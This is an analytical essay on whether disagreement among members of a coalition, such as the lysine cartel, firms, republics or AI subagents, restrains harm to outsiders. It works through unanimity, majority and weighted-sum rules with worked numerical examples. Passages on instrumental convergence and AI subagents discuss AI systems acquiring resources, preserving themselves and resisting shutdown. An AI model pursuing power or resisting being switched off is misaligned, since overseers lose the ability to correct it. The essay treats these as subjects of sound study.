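# Shared instrumental goals and costs imposed on outsiders by unanimous coalitions

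## The claim that internal disagreement restrains organizations, and the objection to it

Writers on politics, business and, lately, artificial intelligence have argued that internal disagreement is a safeguard. According to this moderation argument, if a group's members want different things and each can veto what harms them, the group will not commit everything to a single aim, so it should do less damage than a group or a mind with one fixed purpose. The objection is that a veto restrains a group only where its members disagree, and members who disagree about nearly everything else may still agree to enrich themselves or to shift burdens onto outsiders.

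The makers of lysine, an amino acid that speeds the growth of chickens and pigs, quarrelled in this way. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (Kanne, 2000), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes a June 1992 meeting in Mexico City between three of them: Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) of Illinois and the Japanese firms Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko. The firms agreed easily on a higher price but not on how much each would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market, and Ajinomoto, the old industry leader, thought that was far too much. The meeting ended without a deal on volumes, but the price still rose from 70 cents a pound to $1.05. A former president of ADM had a motto for such agreements: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." An agreement among competing sellers to raise prices, restrict output or divide markets is called a cartel.

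The producers' quarrel over volumes did help customers for a while. Without a deal, each firm had a reason to undercut the others, and in the spring of 1993 the price fell. Late that year most of the producers agreed on their shares, and in January and February 1994 the price stayed at the level they had set. According to a US Department of Justice speech, the cartel could set the price to the penny in every country, effective the next day. Nothing in Kanne's account suggests that any producer objected to buyers paying more.

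### A committee in which every member has a veto

A coalition is a group of agents that acts together under a decision rule. Its members are the agents whose consent the rule requires or counts. An outsider is anyone affected by the coalition's acts who has no say in them, such as the lysine buyers. The status quo is what happens if the members agree on nothing. Under a unanimity rule, the coalition changes the status quo only if no member objects.

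Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. An agent that is unsure what will happen compares its options by the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. A change is a Pareto improvement for the members of a coalition if it makes at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. Economists usually require that a Pareto improvement leave nobody at all worse off, but a coalition under a unanimity rule checks only the effects on its own members.

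A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, either placing one above the other or treating them as equally good. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes a pizza eater whose preferences do not work this way. The eater prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone, but will not trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. These preferences are incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good.

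Wentworth represents the eater as a committee of two subagents, one that cares only about pepperoni and one that cares only about mushrooms. Both must approve any swap. Each pizza has a pair of utilities, with the pepperoni member's first. Plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushrooms (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap if neither number falls and at least one rises, so it will go from (0, 0) to any other pizza, and from (1, 0) to (1, 1). It will not go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the pepperoni member would lose its topping, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse swap for the same reason.

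A weighted-sum maximizer, an agent that adds up its parts' utilities with fixed weights and picks the option with the highest total, could not behave like this. If pepperoni has the larger weight, the agent trades mushrooms for pepperoni whenever it can, and if mushrooms have the larger weight, it does the reverse. If the weights are equal, the two pizzas tie, and adding a penny to either one breaks the tie. The committee refuses the trade even with the penny, because a penny does not make up for lost pepperoni.

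The committee's stubbornness does not make it vulnerable to a money pump, the standard worry about agents without a utility function. In a money pump, a trader leads the agent through a series of swaps, taking a small fee for each, until the agent has the pizza it started with and less money. This works only on preferences that run in a circle. Every swap the committee accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, so if the members value money at all, no series of accepted swaps can leave them with the same pizza and less money.

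Wentworth argues that any non-circular preferences over a finite set of outcomes match those of some unanimous committee, though it may need many members. (He has since come to think that members would do better by making binding deals with one another, which may turn the committee back into something with a single utility function.) The idea appeals to people who worry about AI. A common argument for expecting trouble is that capable agents will be utility maximizers, and that a powerful enough maximizer sacrifices whatever its utility function leaves out. An agent that works like a committee seems hard to exploit but still inclined to leave things alone.

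### The hopeful reading for AI

Richard Ngo, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, presents a more ambitious version in *Coalitional agency* (2024). He hopes for an AI in which each goal acts like a subagent with its own interests. He contrasts this with a "squiggle-maximizer", an AI whose goals have been reduced to making as much as possible of one thing that people have no use for. In the AI he hopes for, the subagents bargain with one another and with a general drive to make the whole system tidier, and outside incentives affect each one's bargaining power. Early, unsophisticated goals may keep their influence in such an agent because they secured it before more sophisticated goals developed.

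Ngo describes himself as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, which is easy for him now that he knows more and has more money. His other example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has been balancing their rights against central power ever since. He hopes that AIs will treat humans as he treats his younger selves, but adds that "we should be careful not to succumb to wishful thinking about this". He also admits that nobody outside the mind enforces these bargains, so later versions of an agent may face great pressure to break promises made by earlier, less intelligent versions.

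This is looser than Wentworth's model, since Ngo's subagents bargain and need not each hold a veto. The comparison with younger selves also assumes that humans would be parties to the bargain among an AI's goals, as a younger self is, and this is the point most in doubt. Whether they would be parties or just live with the result depends on whether one of those goals is about them. A reader who agreed with Ngo offered the Persian and Roman empires as further examples, since both were famously lenient toward local religions and customs, at least for those who surrendered.

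### Firms and republics

Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces the idea that companies are coalitions to the organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March, who wrote in 1963 that individuals have goals and "collectivities of people do not". They described the firm as "basically a coalition without a generally shared, consistent set of goals". Its managers hold it together with side payments, which are transfers from one member to another in return for consent. These may be money or authority, and very often they are promises about policy. Gibbons imagines a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy over finance.

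Cyert and March thought that firms never fully settle such conflicts. *Content and process* (2023), a review of the research that followed, lists what firms do instead: they attend to their goals one after another, leave decisions to separate departments, and build up slack, meaning resources beyond what they need. Slack complicates the moderation argument, because if a firm uses spare resources to keep the peace internally, disagreement among its members gives it an extra reason to acquire them. The review also reports a finding by Obloj and Sengul (2020) that firms with more goals did worse on market share, costs and exports, but not on revenue and margins. It explains the difference by saying that revenue and margins depend less on the firm's other goals. Another possibility, which the finding does not establish, is that departments that disagree about everything else all have a use for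 money.

An older, political source of the claim is *The Federalist 10* (1787), in which James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose common passion or interest sets them against the rights of others or the good of the whole. He thought that no government could remove the causes of faction without destroying liberty, so he proposed to control its effects by enlarging the republic. "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests," he wrote, and a majority is then less likely to have "a common motive to invade the rights of other citizens". Even if the motive exists, the people who share it will find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

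Madison was writing about majority rule rather than vetoes, and he wanted to protect citizens of the republic rather than outsiders. He argued that variety protects people only to the extent that it breaks up the common motive. Where it does not, the remaining protection is the difficulty of organizing. Madison thought this offered little protection in a small society whose citizens assemble in person, and five lysine producers were few enough to meet around one table.

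### The argument in steps

For a coalition under a unanimity rule, the moderation argument comes to this:

1. The members have different final goals, that is, they want different things for their own sake.
2. The coalition changes the status quo only if no member objects, and a member objects to any change that would leave it worse off.
3. The members' disagreement extends to the acts that are dangerous: for any act that would seriously harm outsiders, at least one member would be worse off if the coalition carried it out.
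4. So some member objects to every dangerous act, and the coalition carries out none of them.

A milder version claims only that the coalition will carry out fewer dangerous acts than a single-minded agent would, which requires the third premise to hold much of the time, but not always. The objection to both versions is aimed at this third premise. The first two can fail in practice, since many boards vote by majority and members can misjudge their own interests, but the objection does not depend on that. Even if both hold, they do not support the third. People can differ about what they finally want and still agree about a particular act, for two separate reasons.

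Members of an organization may agree because they share an instrumental goal, which is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Money and power are obvious examples, since they help with so many different ends. The thesis of instrumental convergence applies this idea to AI systems. Members who share such a goal have a reason to act together, even if each plans to use the money or power differently.

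Shared aims of this sort can even make a coalition more single-minded than its members. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probability on the outcomes it favors. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To combine subagents, one multiplies their probabilities together, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight, and rescales the results to sum to one. The group is unanimous if every member $i$ expects at least as much welfare under the combined distribution $P$ as under its own distribution $P_i$:

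$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[W_i] \geq \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[W_i] \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can never combine so that one gains and neither loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. For example, suppose two equally weighted subagents each put just under 60 percent on outcome C, 40 percent on their own pet project, and 0.01 percent on the other's. The combined agent puts about 98 percent on C, and each member's expected welfare rises from about −0.67 to about −0.60. Each subagent's low probability on the other's project nearly eliminates that project, leaving mostly the outcome they both favor. If C is "we control more resources", their disagreement has made the group focus more on gaining resources. Other numbers give different results, and Lee and colleagues also construct groups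 for which no choice of weights benefits everyone.

The other reason is external cost, which is a loss that a decision causes to people who did not take part in it. Members can approve such a decision without wanting the same thing, as long as none of them minds. Suppose the mushrooms that take Wentworth's committee from (1, 0) to (1, 1) come off a neighbor's plate. The members' utilities are the same as before, so they vote the same way. Wentworth has remarked that in a market everyone has a veto but cares only about their own basket of goods. The condition in Lee and colleagues' paper likewise has one inequality for each member and none for anybody else. Madison saw the temptation in taxation, where every shilling that the stronger party imposes on the weaker is "a shilling saved to their own pockets".

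A higher lysine price made money for every producer and imposed a loss on every buyer. In other cases, the gain and the harm occur separately. A coalition that finds unclaimed ore gains power without immediately hurting anyone. The danger lies in what it does later, and its members may well quarrel over how to divide the ore before then, as the lysine producers did over volumes. If a factory's owners agree on nothing except dumping their waste into a river that none of them drinks from, the harm is immediate, and they may have very little to quarrel over.

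The two problems also have different remedies. Adding members with different goals does little to curb a shared pursuit of money or power, because most new members will find these useful too. It can prevent harm to outsiders if the new member is someone who would be harmed, or who cares about that person. A reader of Wentworth's model proposed roughly this for AI, suggesting that the committee include one subagent that vetoes every plan to keep people from switching the system off. Wentworth replied that someone would still have to build a subagent that wants to leave the switch alone, which was the original problem.

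## What a unanimity rule blocks and what it lets through

Let $u_i(y)$ be the utility that member $i$ gets from outcome $y$. A coalition under a unanimity rule moves from the status quo $x$ to $y$ only if

$$u_i(y) \geq u_i(x) \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

Outsiders' utilities do not appear, so an act can ruin them and still satisfy the condition.

Replacing the veto with a weighted sum would not bring the outsiders back in. The economist John Harsanyi derived such sums from two assumptions in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that the members and the group all compare risky options by expected utility, and that the group respects its members' agreement: if every member finds $y$ at least as good as $x$, so does the group. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus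 a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

$$U(y) = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i(y) + \beta, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0.$$

If every member likes two options equally well, the group must too, even if one option leaves outsiders far worse off. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities, and it must be a linear function of them because the group and its members all maximize expected utility. Outsiders' welfare gets no direct weight and can affect the group's utility only if a member cares about it.

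Loosening the assumptions a little does not help outsiders. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) describes an extension to members with incomplete preferences, who each have a set of utility functions. The group may then also have a set, but each function in it is still a weighted sum of members' functions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) lets the group violate its members' agreement by up to some fixed amount, and proves that the group's utility function then stays within half that amount of a weighted sum of members' functions. A group that departs only slightly from its members' agreement can therefore show only slight concern for outsiders.

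Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that fixing them requires further assumptions, including one that rules out favoritism. A unanimity rule avoids the problem because it is equivalent to requiring agreement under every possible set of weights, a connection that appears in Danan (2022), *Partial Utilitarianism*. All the members find $y$ at least as good as $x$ exactly when every weighted sum of their utilities ranks $y$ at least as high. The committee therefore behaves like a panel of maximizers, one for each way of weighting the members, that acts only when all of them agree. This makes it more cautious than any single maximizer, but only on matters where the maximizers differ.

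### Three options

Suppose that members A, B and C are considering three options, with everyone's utility from the status quo set at 0. Option Q benefits A and B but harms C. Option R benefits all three members and lowers outsiders' utility by 12. Option S repairs an old harm to outsiders but leaves A slightly worse off.

| Option | A | B | C | Outsiders | Unanimity | Majority | Equal-weight sum of members |
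|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | +4 | +4 | −6 | 0 | Blocks | Accepts | Accepts (+2) |
| R | +3 | +3 | +3 | −12 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts (+9) |
| S | −1 | 0 | 0 | +10 | Blocks | Rejects | Rejects (−1) |

The majority column assumes that members who neither gain nor lose abstain. C vetoes Q, which both a majority and a maximizer that weights the members equally would accept. (A and B could offer C a side payment out of their combined gain of 8, but suppose for now that they cannot.) All three rules accept R and none accepts S. The committee therefore differs from the maximizer only on Q, which does not affect outsiders.

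Other weights can change only the verdict on Q, which the maximizer rejects if C's utility carries more than 40 percent of the total weight. No choice of weights makes it reject R, since any weighted average of three 3s is 3, and none makes it prefer S to the status quo. Peitler and Schlag derive several methods for treating people equally, one of which rescales each member's utilities across the four outcomes so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. This doesn't change the verdicts on R and S either. They change only when the sum includes the outsiders. With everyone weighted equally, Q is still worth 2, but R is worth −3 and S is worth 9.

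A veto sometimes benefits outsiders by luck. If Q also left them 12 worse off, C's objection would spare them that loss, and to this extent the moderation argument is right. But C would object just as firmly if Q left outsiders 12 better off.

An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows that the outcome depends on who has a vote. A planner must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. In one, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If the children decide by majority, they vote four to one for the extra toys. If recovery is the status quo and each child has a veto, the sick child blocks the change. But if only the four healthy children have votes, they unanimously choose the extra toys.

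### One member who cares

If C counts each unit of outsiders' loss or gain as $w$ units of C's own, C's payoff from R becomes $3 - 12w$, which is negative when $w$ exceeds 0.25. Even a weight slightly above a quarter is therefore enough for C to block R, as long as A and B cannot compensate C for agreeing or go ahead without C. The threshold is C's gain divided by the outsiders' loss, so it would rise to 0.5 if C gained 6 from R instead of 3.

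C's concern has less effect under the other rules. Under majority rule, A and B outvote C however much C cares. The equal-weight maximizer's total for R is $9 - 12w$, so it chooses R unless $w$ exceeds 0.75. A unanimity rule is therefore better at stopping a new harm to outsiders if even one member minds the harm.

The maximizer does better with S. C gains $10w$ from the repair and now wants it, but A still loses 1 and vetoes it. The maximizer's total is $10w - 1$, so it accepts S when $w$ exceeds 0.1. If $w$ is 0.3, the committee does neither R nor S, while the maximizer does both.

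The spread of concern among the members also matters. Suppose all three have a weight of 0.2. Together they care twice as much as C alone did at 0.3, yet R passes, because each member still comes out ahead by $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$. S passes too, since A now values the outsiders' gain at 2 and loses only 1. A committee whose members all care a little will do some harm and repair some, while a committee with one conscientious member and two indifferent ones mostly leaves things as they are.

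### Contested and shared dimensions

Political scientists have a geometric version of the same rule. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argued that a country's capacity for change falls as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he represents possible policies as points on a map. Each player has a favorite point and prefers policies nearer to it. A circle centered on that point and drawn through the status quo therefore contains every policy the player likes better than the status quo. Under a unanimity rule, a policy can replace the status quo only if it lies where all the circles overlap, an area Tsebelis calls the winset.

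The winset can be very small or empty, and then the members block each other. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, whose governments normally decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers until 1987. That year the Single European Act introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than a simple majority. Within five years the governments had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. Other things also changed in those years, but the case is some evidence that vetoes had been holding legislation back.

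Suppose a coalition's two members want to spend its money in opposite ways, but both want it to have 10 more units. Let the horizontal axis be how the money is spent and the vertical axis be how much there is, with the status quo at (0, 0). Member 1's favorite point is (−3, 10) and member 2's is (3, 10), so each starts about 10.4 away from the point they want. A sideways move to (1, 0) brings member 2 closer but leaves member 1 about 10.8 away, so member 1 objects. Member 2 objects to any sideways move to the left for the same reason. A move straight up to (0, 10) leaves each of them only 3 away, so both approve.

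How far apart the members are horizontally doesn't affect whether they approve the upward move. For a member whose favorite point is $(a, 10)$, the squared distance from the status quo is $a^2 + 100$, and from a point straight above it, $(0, y)$, it is $a^2 + (y - 10)^2$. The $a^2$ cancels, so the member approves of any $y$ between 0 and 20, whatever the value of $a$. The lysine producers were in roughly this position in Mexico City, with market shares on the horizontal axis and the price on the vertical.

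The shared aim can also break the deadlock over the contested one. Member 1 would reject a sideways move alone but would accept (3, 10), member 2's favorite point, because it is only 6 away from member 1's own. If member 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, member 2 gets everything it wants, and member 1 consents for the money. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the player who makes such proposals the agenda setter and observes that the position is less valuable when the winset is smaller. A shared desire for resources enlarges the winset, so it makes control of the agenda more valuable.

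The effect of adding a member depends on where that member stands. A newcomer at (0, 10), between the other two, changes nothing. Tsebelis says that the existing players absorb such a newcomer. His short proof supposes that all the existing players prefer some point X to the status quo and the newcomer does not. The perpendicular bisector of the segment from the status quo to X separates the points nearer to X from those nearer to the status quo. The existing players are all on X's side of this line and the newcomer is not, so the newcomer cannot be between them.

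In France, for example, the president could refuse to sign government ordinances. This power matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. But when the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

A newcomer with a more extreme view of how to spend the money, say at (6, 10), shrinks the winset, but only by ruling out some of the moves that combine more money with a change in its use. The existing members had already blocked every purely sideways move, and the newcomer approves of the purely upward one. If members 1 and 2 had both been on the left, a newcomer on the right would have mattered a great deal, because it would have stopped them from moving policy left together, but it still would not have stopped them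 from agreeing to get richer.

Only a member who disagrees with the others about money can restrain the upward move. A newcomer at (0, 1), who wants only a little more, approves of nothing higher than 2. Someone harmed by the coalition's growth might have a favorite point at (0, −5) and, with a veto, would stop the growth. Madison thought that two dissimilar legislative chambers would make what he called "sinister combinations" less likely, but in this model that is true only if the chambers differ about the combination's goal.

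The model assumes that members want there to be more money, whoever ends up controlling it. But if member 1 expects member 2 to take the gains and spend them badly, member 1 may prefer no gains at all.

### Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought much better of unanimity. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group that will make many decisions, and they divide that person's expected costs into two kinds. External costs come from what other people do, and they count the losses of outvoted participants among these. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement.

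Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* relates both to the number of people who must agree. If any one person can act for the whole group, external costs are high. Buchanan and Tullock describe a town where any resident can have their street repaired at taxpayers' expense. Each resident orders repairs that mostly other people pay for, and the town spends too much on its roads. The more people who must agree, the fewer decisions each person can expect to go against them. The expected external cost reaches zero only when everyone must agree, because nobody willingly accepts a loss they can prevent.

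Decision-making costs rise instead, and they rise fastest near unanimity. If a rule requires the consent of only some of the group, the others can turn away from anyone who asks too much. If it requires everyone's, each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)" and can hold out for the entire gain. Some towns have dealt with this by letting owners of at least 20 percent of the nearby property protest against an exception to the zoning rules, so that one stubborn owner is not enough to stop it. Laboratory experiments can test how steeply these costs climb in practice.

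A sensible person picks the rule with the lowest combined cost, which for most government activities requires less than unanimity. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would always be best. Buchanan and Tullock write in *The Rule of Unanimity* that majority rule is only "one among many practical expedients". Chen and Ordeshook (1998) similarly treat unanimity as the natural limit of devices like federalism and two-chamber legislatures, which protect minorities by raising the number of votes needed for change.

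Other writers accept the aim and look for a better rule. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) consider voters who each know something the others do not. Protecting minorities can then make it harder to pool what the voters know, and the paper argues that majority rule with a right of veto largely solves the problem. The group in their model wants a reform exactly when it is a Pareto improvement for the group, a standard that option R meets.

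Buchanan and Tullock's argument has the same limit. A unanimity rule reduces external costs to zero for the people whose consent it requires, so it removes all external costs only if everyone affected has a vote. Someone outside the group cannot block a decision, and has no reason to expect fewer losses just because more insiders must agree.

Buchanan and Tullock come close to this condition in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, where they ask how large the deciding group should be. A family's choices about schooling affect its neighbors, then the town and the state, and very faintly a family across the country. They would enlarge the group as long as the spillovers across its boundary do more harm than the extra bargaining that new members bring. Since bargaining gets harder as a group grows, the best group by this standard will often leave out some people whom its decisions hurt.

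Insiders may also have no reason to give outsiders a vote. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose a voting rule without knowing whether they will later be on the winning or losing side, which gives everyone a reason to want protection for losers. They concede that members of a dominant group with purely economic motives "would never rationally choose" to give the less fortunate an equal part in government, but they caution against making too much of this, since coalitions tend not to last where people can move between groups. That may be a fair answer for many societies, but it does little for lysine buyers, because a lysine producer knows which side of the market it will be on next year.

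### Harms already in place

Under a unanimity rule, a new vote only adds the power to refuse a proposal. Giving the outsiders a vote would therefore stop R, but it would not bring about S, because A would still object.

Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that if a factory's smoke really damages the houses around it, some scheme for cleaning the air can win everyone's consent. In their example, the neighbors pay a tax that subsidizes the owners for the cost of a smoke-abatement machine. The same reasoning holds in option S, where outsiders who stand to gain 10 could easily compensate A for losing 1. But the victims pay for the cleanup, because the smoke is the status quo and they need the owners' consent to change it. The smoke continues if the neighbors are too poor to pay, and it may continue if there are too many of them to organize. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge the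 second problem, writing that nearly everyone's consent can be so hard to get that such harms persist. This is one of their reasons for accepting decisions by less than unanimity.

Tsebelis therefore declines to say whether policy stability is good. Whether people want many veto players or few will depend on whether they like the status quo. He mentions France before the revolution and South Africa under minority rule as cases where the ability to change policy quickly would have been desirable. Economists have blamed divided governments for budget deficits, but he thinks that many veto players preserve whatever level of deficit a country is used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Dissimilar chambers make it harder to form a sinister combination and, for the same reason, harder to undo an existing one.

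A similar problem can arise within one person. Some economists treat an inconsistent person as a committee of selves, one for each way of framing a choice, much as Wentworth treats the pizza eater. *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) examines an economy of such people. Their selves agree on so little that for a great many allocations of goods, and sometimes all of them, no change would win unanimous consent. This can still be true of the existing allocation after someone introduces a small external cost, such as a little smoke, so an economist who relied on agreement alone would have no grounds for removing the smoke. Mandler proposes adding up utilities instead, which means comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

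The effect of a unanimity rule depends heavily on what happens if the coalition agrees on nothing. Tsebelis remarks that "default outcome" would be a more exact term for what he calls the status quo, since a legislature's rules may specify a result other than the continuation of present conditions. Suppose that A's permission to harm the outsiders expires every year unless all three members renew it. Renewal is worth 1 to A, nothing to B and $-10w$ to C. If C cares about the outsiders at all, C can now end the harm by refusing to renew, whereas under the old arrangement A could block S. The expiry date does nothing for outsiders if no member cares about them. If it applied to everything the coalition did, any member could threaten each year to end a useful arrangement unless the others made concessions.

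## Why members with different ends can want the same means

Two members who disagree about how to spend money can still both want more of it. In writing about AI, the usual explanation for this kind of agreement is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means help with almost any end. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro advanced it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. In Bostrom's version, certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates: staying alive, keeping one's final goals from being changed, acquiring resources and information, getting better at thinking, and keeping options open. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants clean rivers can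 both use electricity, and neither can keep working toward its goal if it stops existing.

This claim is about individual agents. A coalition can act on it only if the same means suits all the members at once and they are willing to pursue it together.

### A shrinking list of shared subgoals

*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, a short online essay, argues that a group's members will converge on the same means because their goals differ. It starts with two agents whose goals are different but do not conflict. They have a reason to work together if some action would help both and is harder for either to take alone. As more agents join, the group can do more, but its list of shared subgoals gets shorter, because a subgoal stays on the list only if it is useful to every member. Any subgoal still on the list after many agents have joined must be useful for a great variety of purposes,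 which is what makes it convergent.

As a coalition grows, the subgoals that all its members share can quickly narrow to the most general ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 narrow subgoals, each useful to half of all possible members, and 5 general ones, each useful to 99 percent, and that members' needs are independent. A lone agent can use about 500 of the narrow subgoals and nearly all the general ones. Ten members share about one narrow subgoal, since $1000 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 1$, and between four and five general ones. A hundred members share no narrow subgoals and about two general ones. With enough members, they no longer share even the general ones. The essay acknowledges this and suggests that large subgroups may still form around general subgoals if the returns to working together grow faster than the group.

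Under a unanimity rule, a project can pass even if some members have no use for it, as long as none of them objects. Someone with no interest in astronomy will let the others build a telescope if it costs them nothing. The list of approved projects shrinks only when projects draw on something the members share, such as a budget, because a member who gets nothing from a project then has a reason to object.

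According to the essay, groups are likely to want some things more than a lone agent would, including better communication and organization, and any resource that members can share without using it up. For example, ten members can all use the same administrator password for a computer system, whereas they would have to split a sum of money.

The essay acknowledges that its idea falls somewhere between a truism and a claim that the facts contradict. It also assumes that the members' goals do not conflict, and says only that things get "a lot more complicated" if they do. That is a large assumption to bring to the moderation argument, which is about members whose goals do conflict. One reader replied that agents who disliked where the group was heading could coordinate to stop it, but thought this would be more fragile than the original tendency.

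### Patient and impatient owners

Economists have proved something similar about the owners of companies. Owners who want to spend now and owners who are saving will prefer the same plan if they can all borrow and lend at the same interest rate. Suppose that rate is 10 percent, and a company can adopt a plan that pays 100 now or one that pays 120 in a year. The 120 is worth $120/1.1 \approx 109.1$ today, because a bank will lend that much against it. The table shows what a sole owner could spend under each plan. Part owners could spend amounts in proportion to their shares.

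| When the owner wants to spend | Plan paying 100 now | Plan paying 120 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 100 | 109.1 |
| 50 now, the rest in a year | 50, then 55 | 50, then 65 |
| Everything in a year | 110 | 120 |

The second plan is better in every row, so the owners can all vote for it even if they disagree about when to spend. In lecture slides for an economics course, Parks and Zivot call this the Fisher separation theorem. An investor first picks the investment that yields the most wealth, a choice that does not depend on preferences, and then decides when to spend it. In a passage from his 1970 textbook quoted by the economics website Econlib, Jack Hirshleifer limits the principle to perfect competition and complete markets. Under those conditions, wealth is an instrumental goal that all the owners share.

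Owners can disagree once these conditions fail. If banks charge 25 percent on loans but pay 10 percent on savings, the later payment is worth 96 today to an owner who has to borrow. That owner now prefers the first plan, while the saver still prefers the second.

### How shareholders come to disagree

The reasoning also applies to risky plans if owners can trade suitable securities at prices the company does not affect. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977) explain in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm* that with fixed prices, a rise in the company's value lets every owner afford more of whatever they like.

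"Suitable" means that anything the company might produce has a market price. Economists call this condition spanning, which means that for every feasible plan, some combination of traded securities pays exactly what the plan would pay. Take a farm that can plant either a crop that does well in dry years or one that does well in wet years. If the owners can buy insurance against both kinds of weather, they can compare the crops by market value and trade away any risk they dislike. Without the insurance, an owner whose other income falls in dry years wants the first crop, and an owner whose other income falls in wet years wants the second. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of this research, point out that profit is not well defined in such a case, because part of what the company would produce has no market price.

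Owners may also care about the company's prices because they are its customers. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine an economy whose only car maker must paint all its cars blue or all of them pink. Blue cars would sell better, but a shareholder who badly wants a pink one may vote for pink and accept the loss. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) mentions the more ordinary case of a General Motors shareholder who buys cars and wants them to be cheap. Another shareholder who works for the company may want higher wages.

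Owners can also disagree because they trade their shares. An owner who is about to sell cares about today's share price, while one who is staying cares about what the company will produce. Grossman and Stiglitz show that spanning alone is not enough for agreement once owners trade.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proves that if each company is negligible relative to the whole economy, its shareholders will want it to maximize the market value of its shares, with or without spanning, although they may disagree about how. Zierhut and Hara doubt that this result applies widely, because the proof requires each production plan to lead to only one market equilibrium, which limits it to a few kinds of utility function. They conclude that, in general, the more imperfect the market, the weaker the form of agreement owners can reach. Grossman and Stiglitz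 call value maximization "empirically false" as a theory of what companies do, and think it fails to explain why shareholders quarrel at meetings and fight over takeovers.

The condition about prices also matters to outsiders. A company that cannot affect prices cannot overcharge anyone, even if its owners want more profit. If it can affect prices, Zierhut and Hara explain, the owners bear the effects of any price change themselves when everyone in the economy owns part of the company, but a smaller controlling group can gain by moving prices against everyone else. The lysine producers were a small group of this kind. "Shareholder unanimity is not a welfare standard," Zierhut and Hara write. Even a company with no influence over prices can harm outsiders without paying for the damage. For example, if the plan that pays 120 also polluted a river, the table above would not show it.

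### Owners who mind the damage

Hart and Zingales ask how shareholders vote if they care about such damage. In their model a company chooses between a clean action, which harms nobody, and a dirty one, which earns more but does damage $d$ to people outside the company. An owner who feels responsible for the choice puts weight $\lambda$ on social surplus, meaning profit minus damage, and weight $1-\lambda$ on profit alone. For an owner with a fraction $\alpha$ of the shares, the dirty action is worth

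$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\pi_{\text{dirty}} + \lambda\,\alpha\,(\pi_{\text{dirty}} - d) = \alpha\,(\pi_{\text{dirty}} - \lambda d),$$

and the clean action is worth $\alpha\,\pi_{\text{clean}}$. The owner therefore votes for the clean action only if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{\text{dirty}} - \pi_{\text{clean}}}{d}.$$

If the dirty profit is 10, the clean profit 8 and the damage 5, the threshold is $2/5 = 0.4$. The clean action is better for society, since 8 is more than $10 - 5$. But an owner who gives the damage a weight of 0.3 values the dirty action at $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$ and votes for it. The same ratio, private gain divided by outsiders' loss, determined whether member C would block option R.

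The size of an owner's stake doesn't affect the threshold because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for their own share of the consequences. An owner of 1 percent compares an extra profit of 0.02 with damage of 0.05. If that owner felt responsible for the whole 5, a weight below 0.01 would be enough for a clean vote, so almost any small shareholder with a conscience would vote that way. Hart and Zingales chose the proportional version to avoid this, so their threshold depends heavily on a guess about moral psychology.

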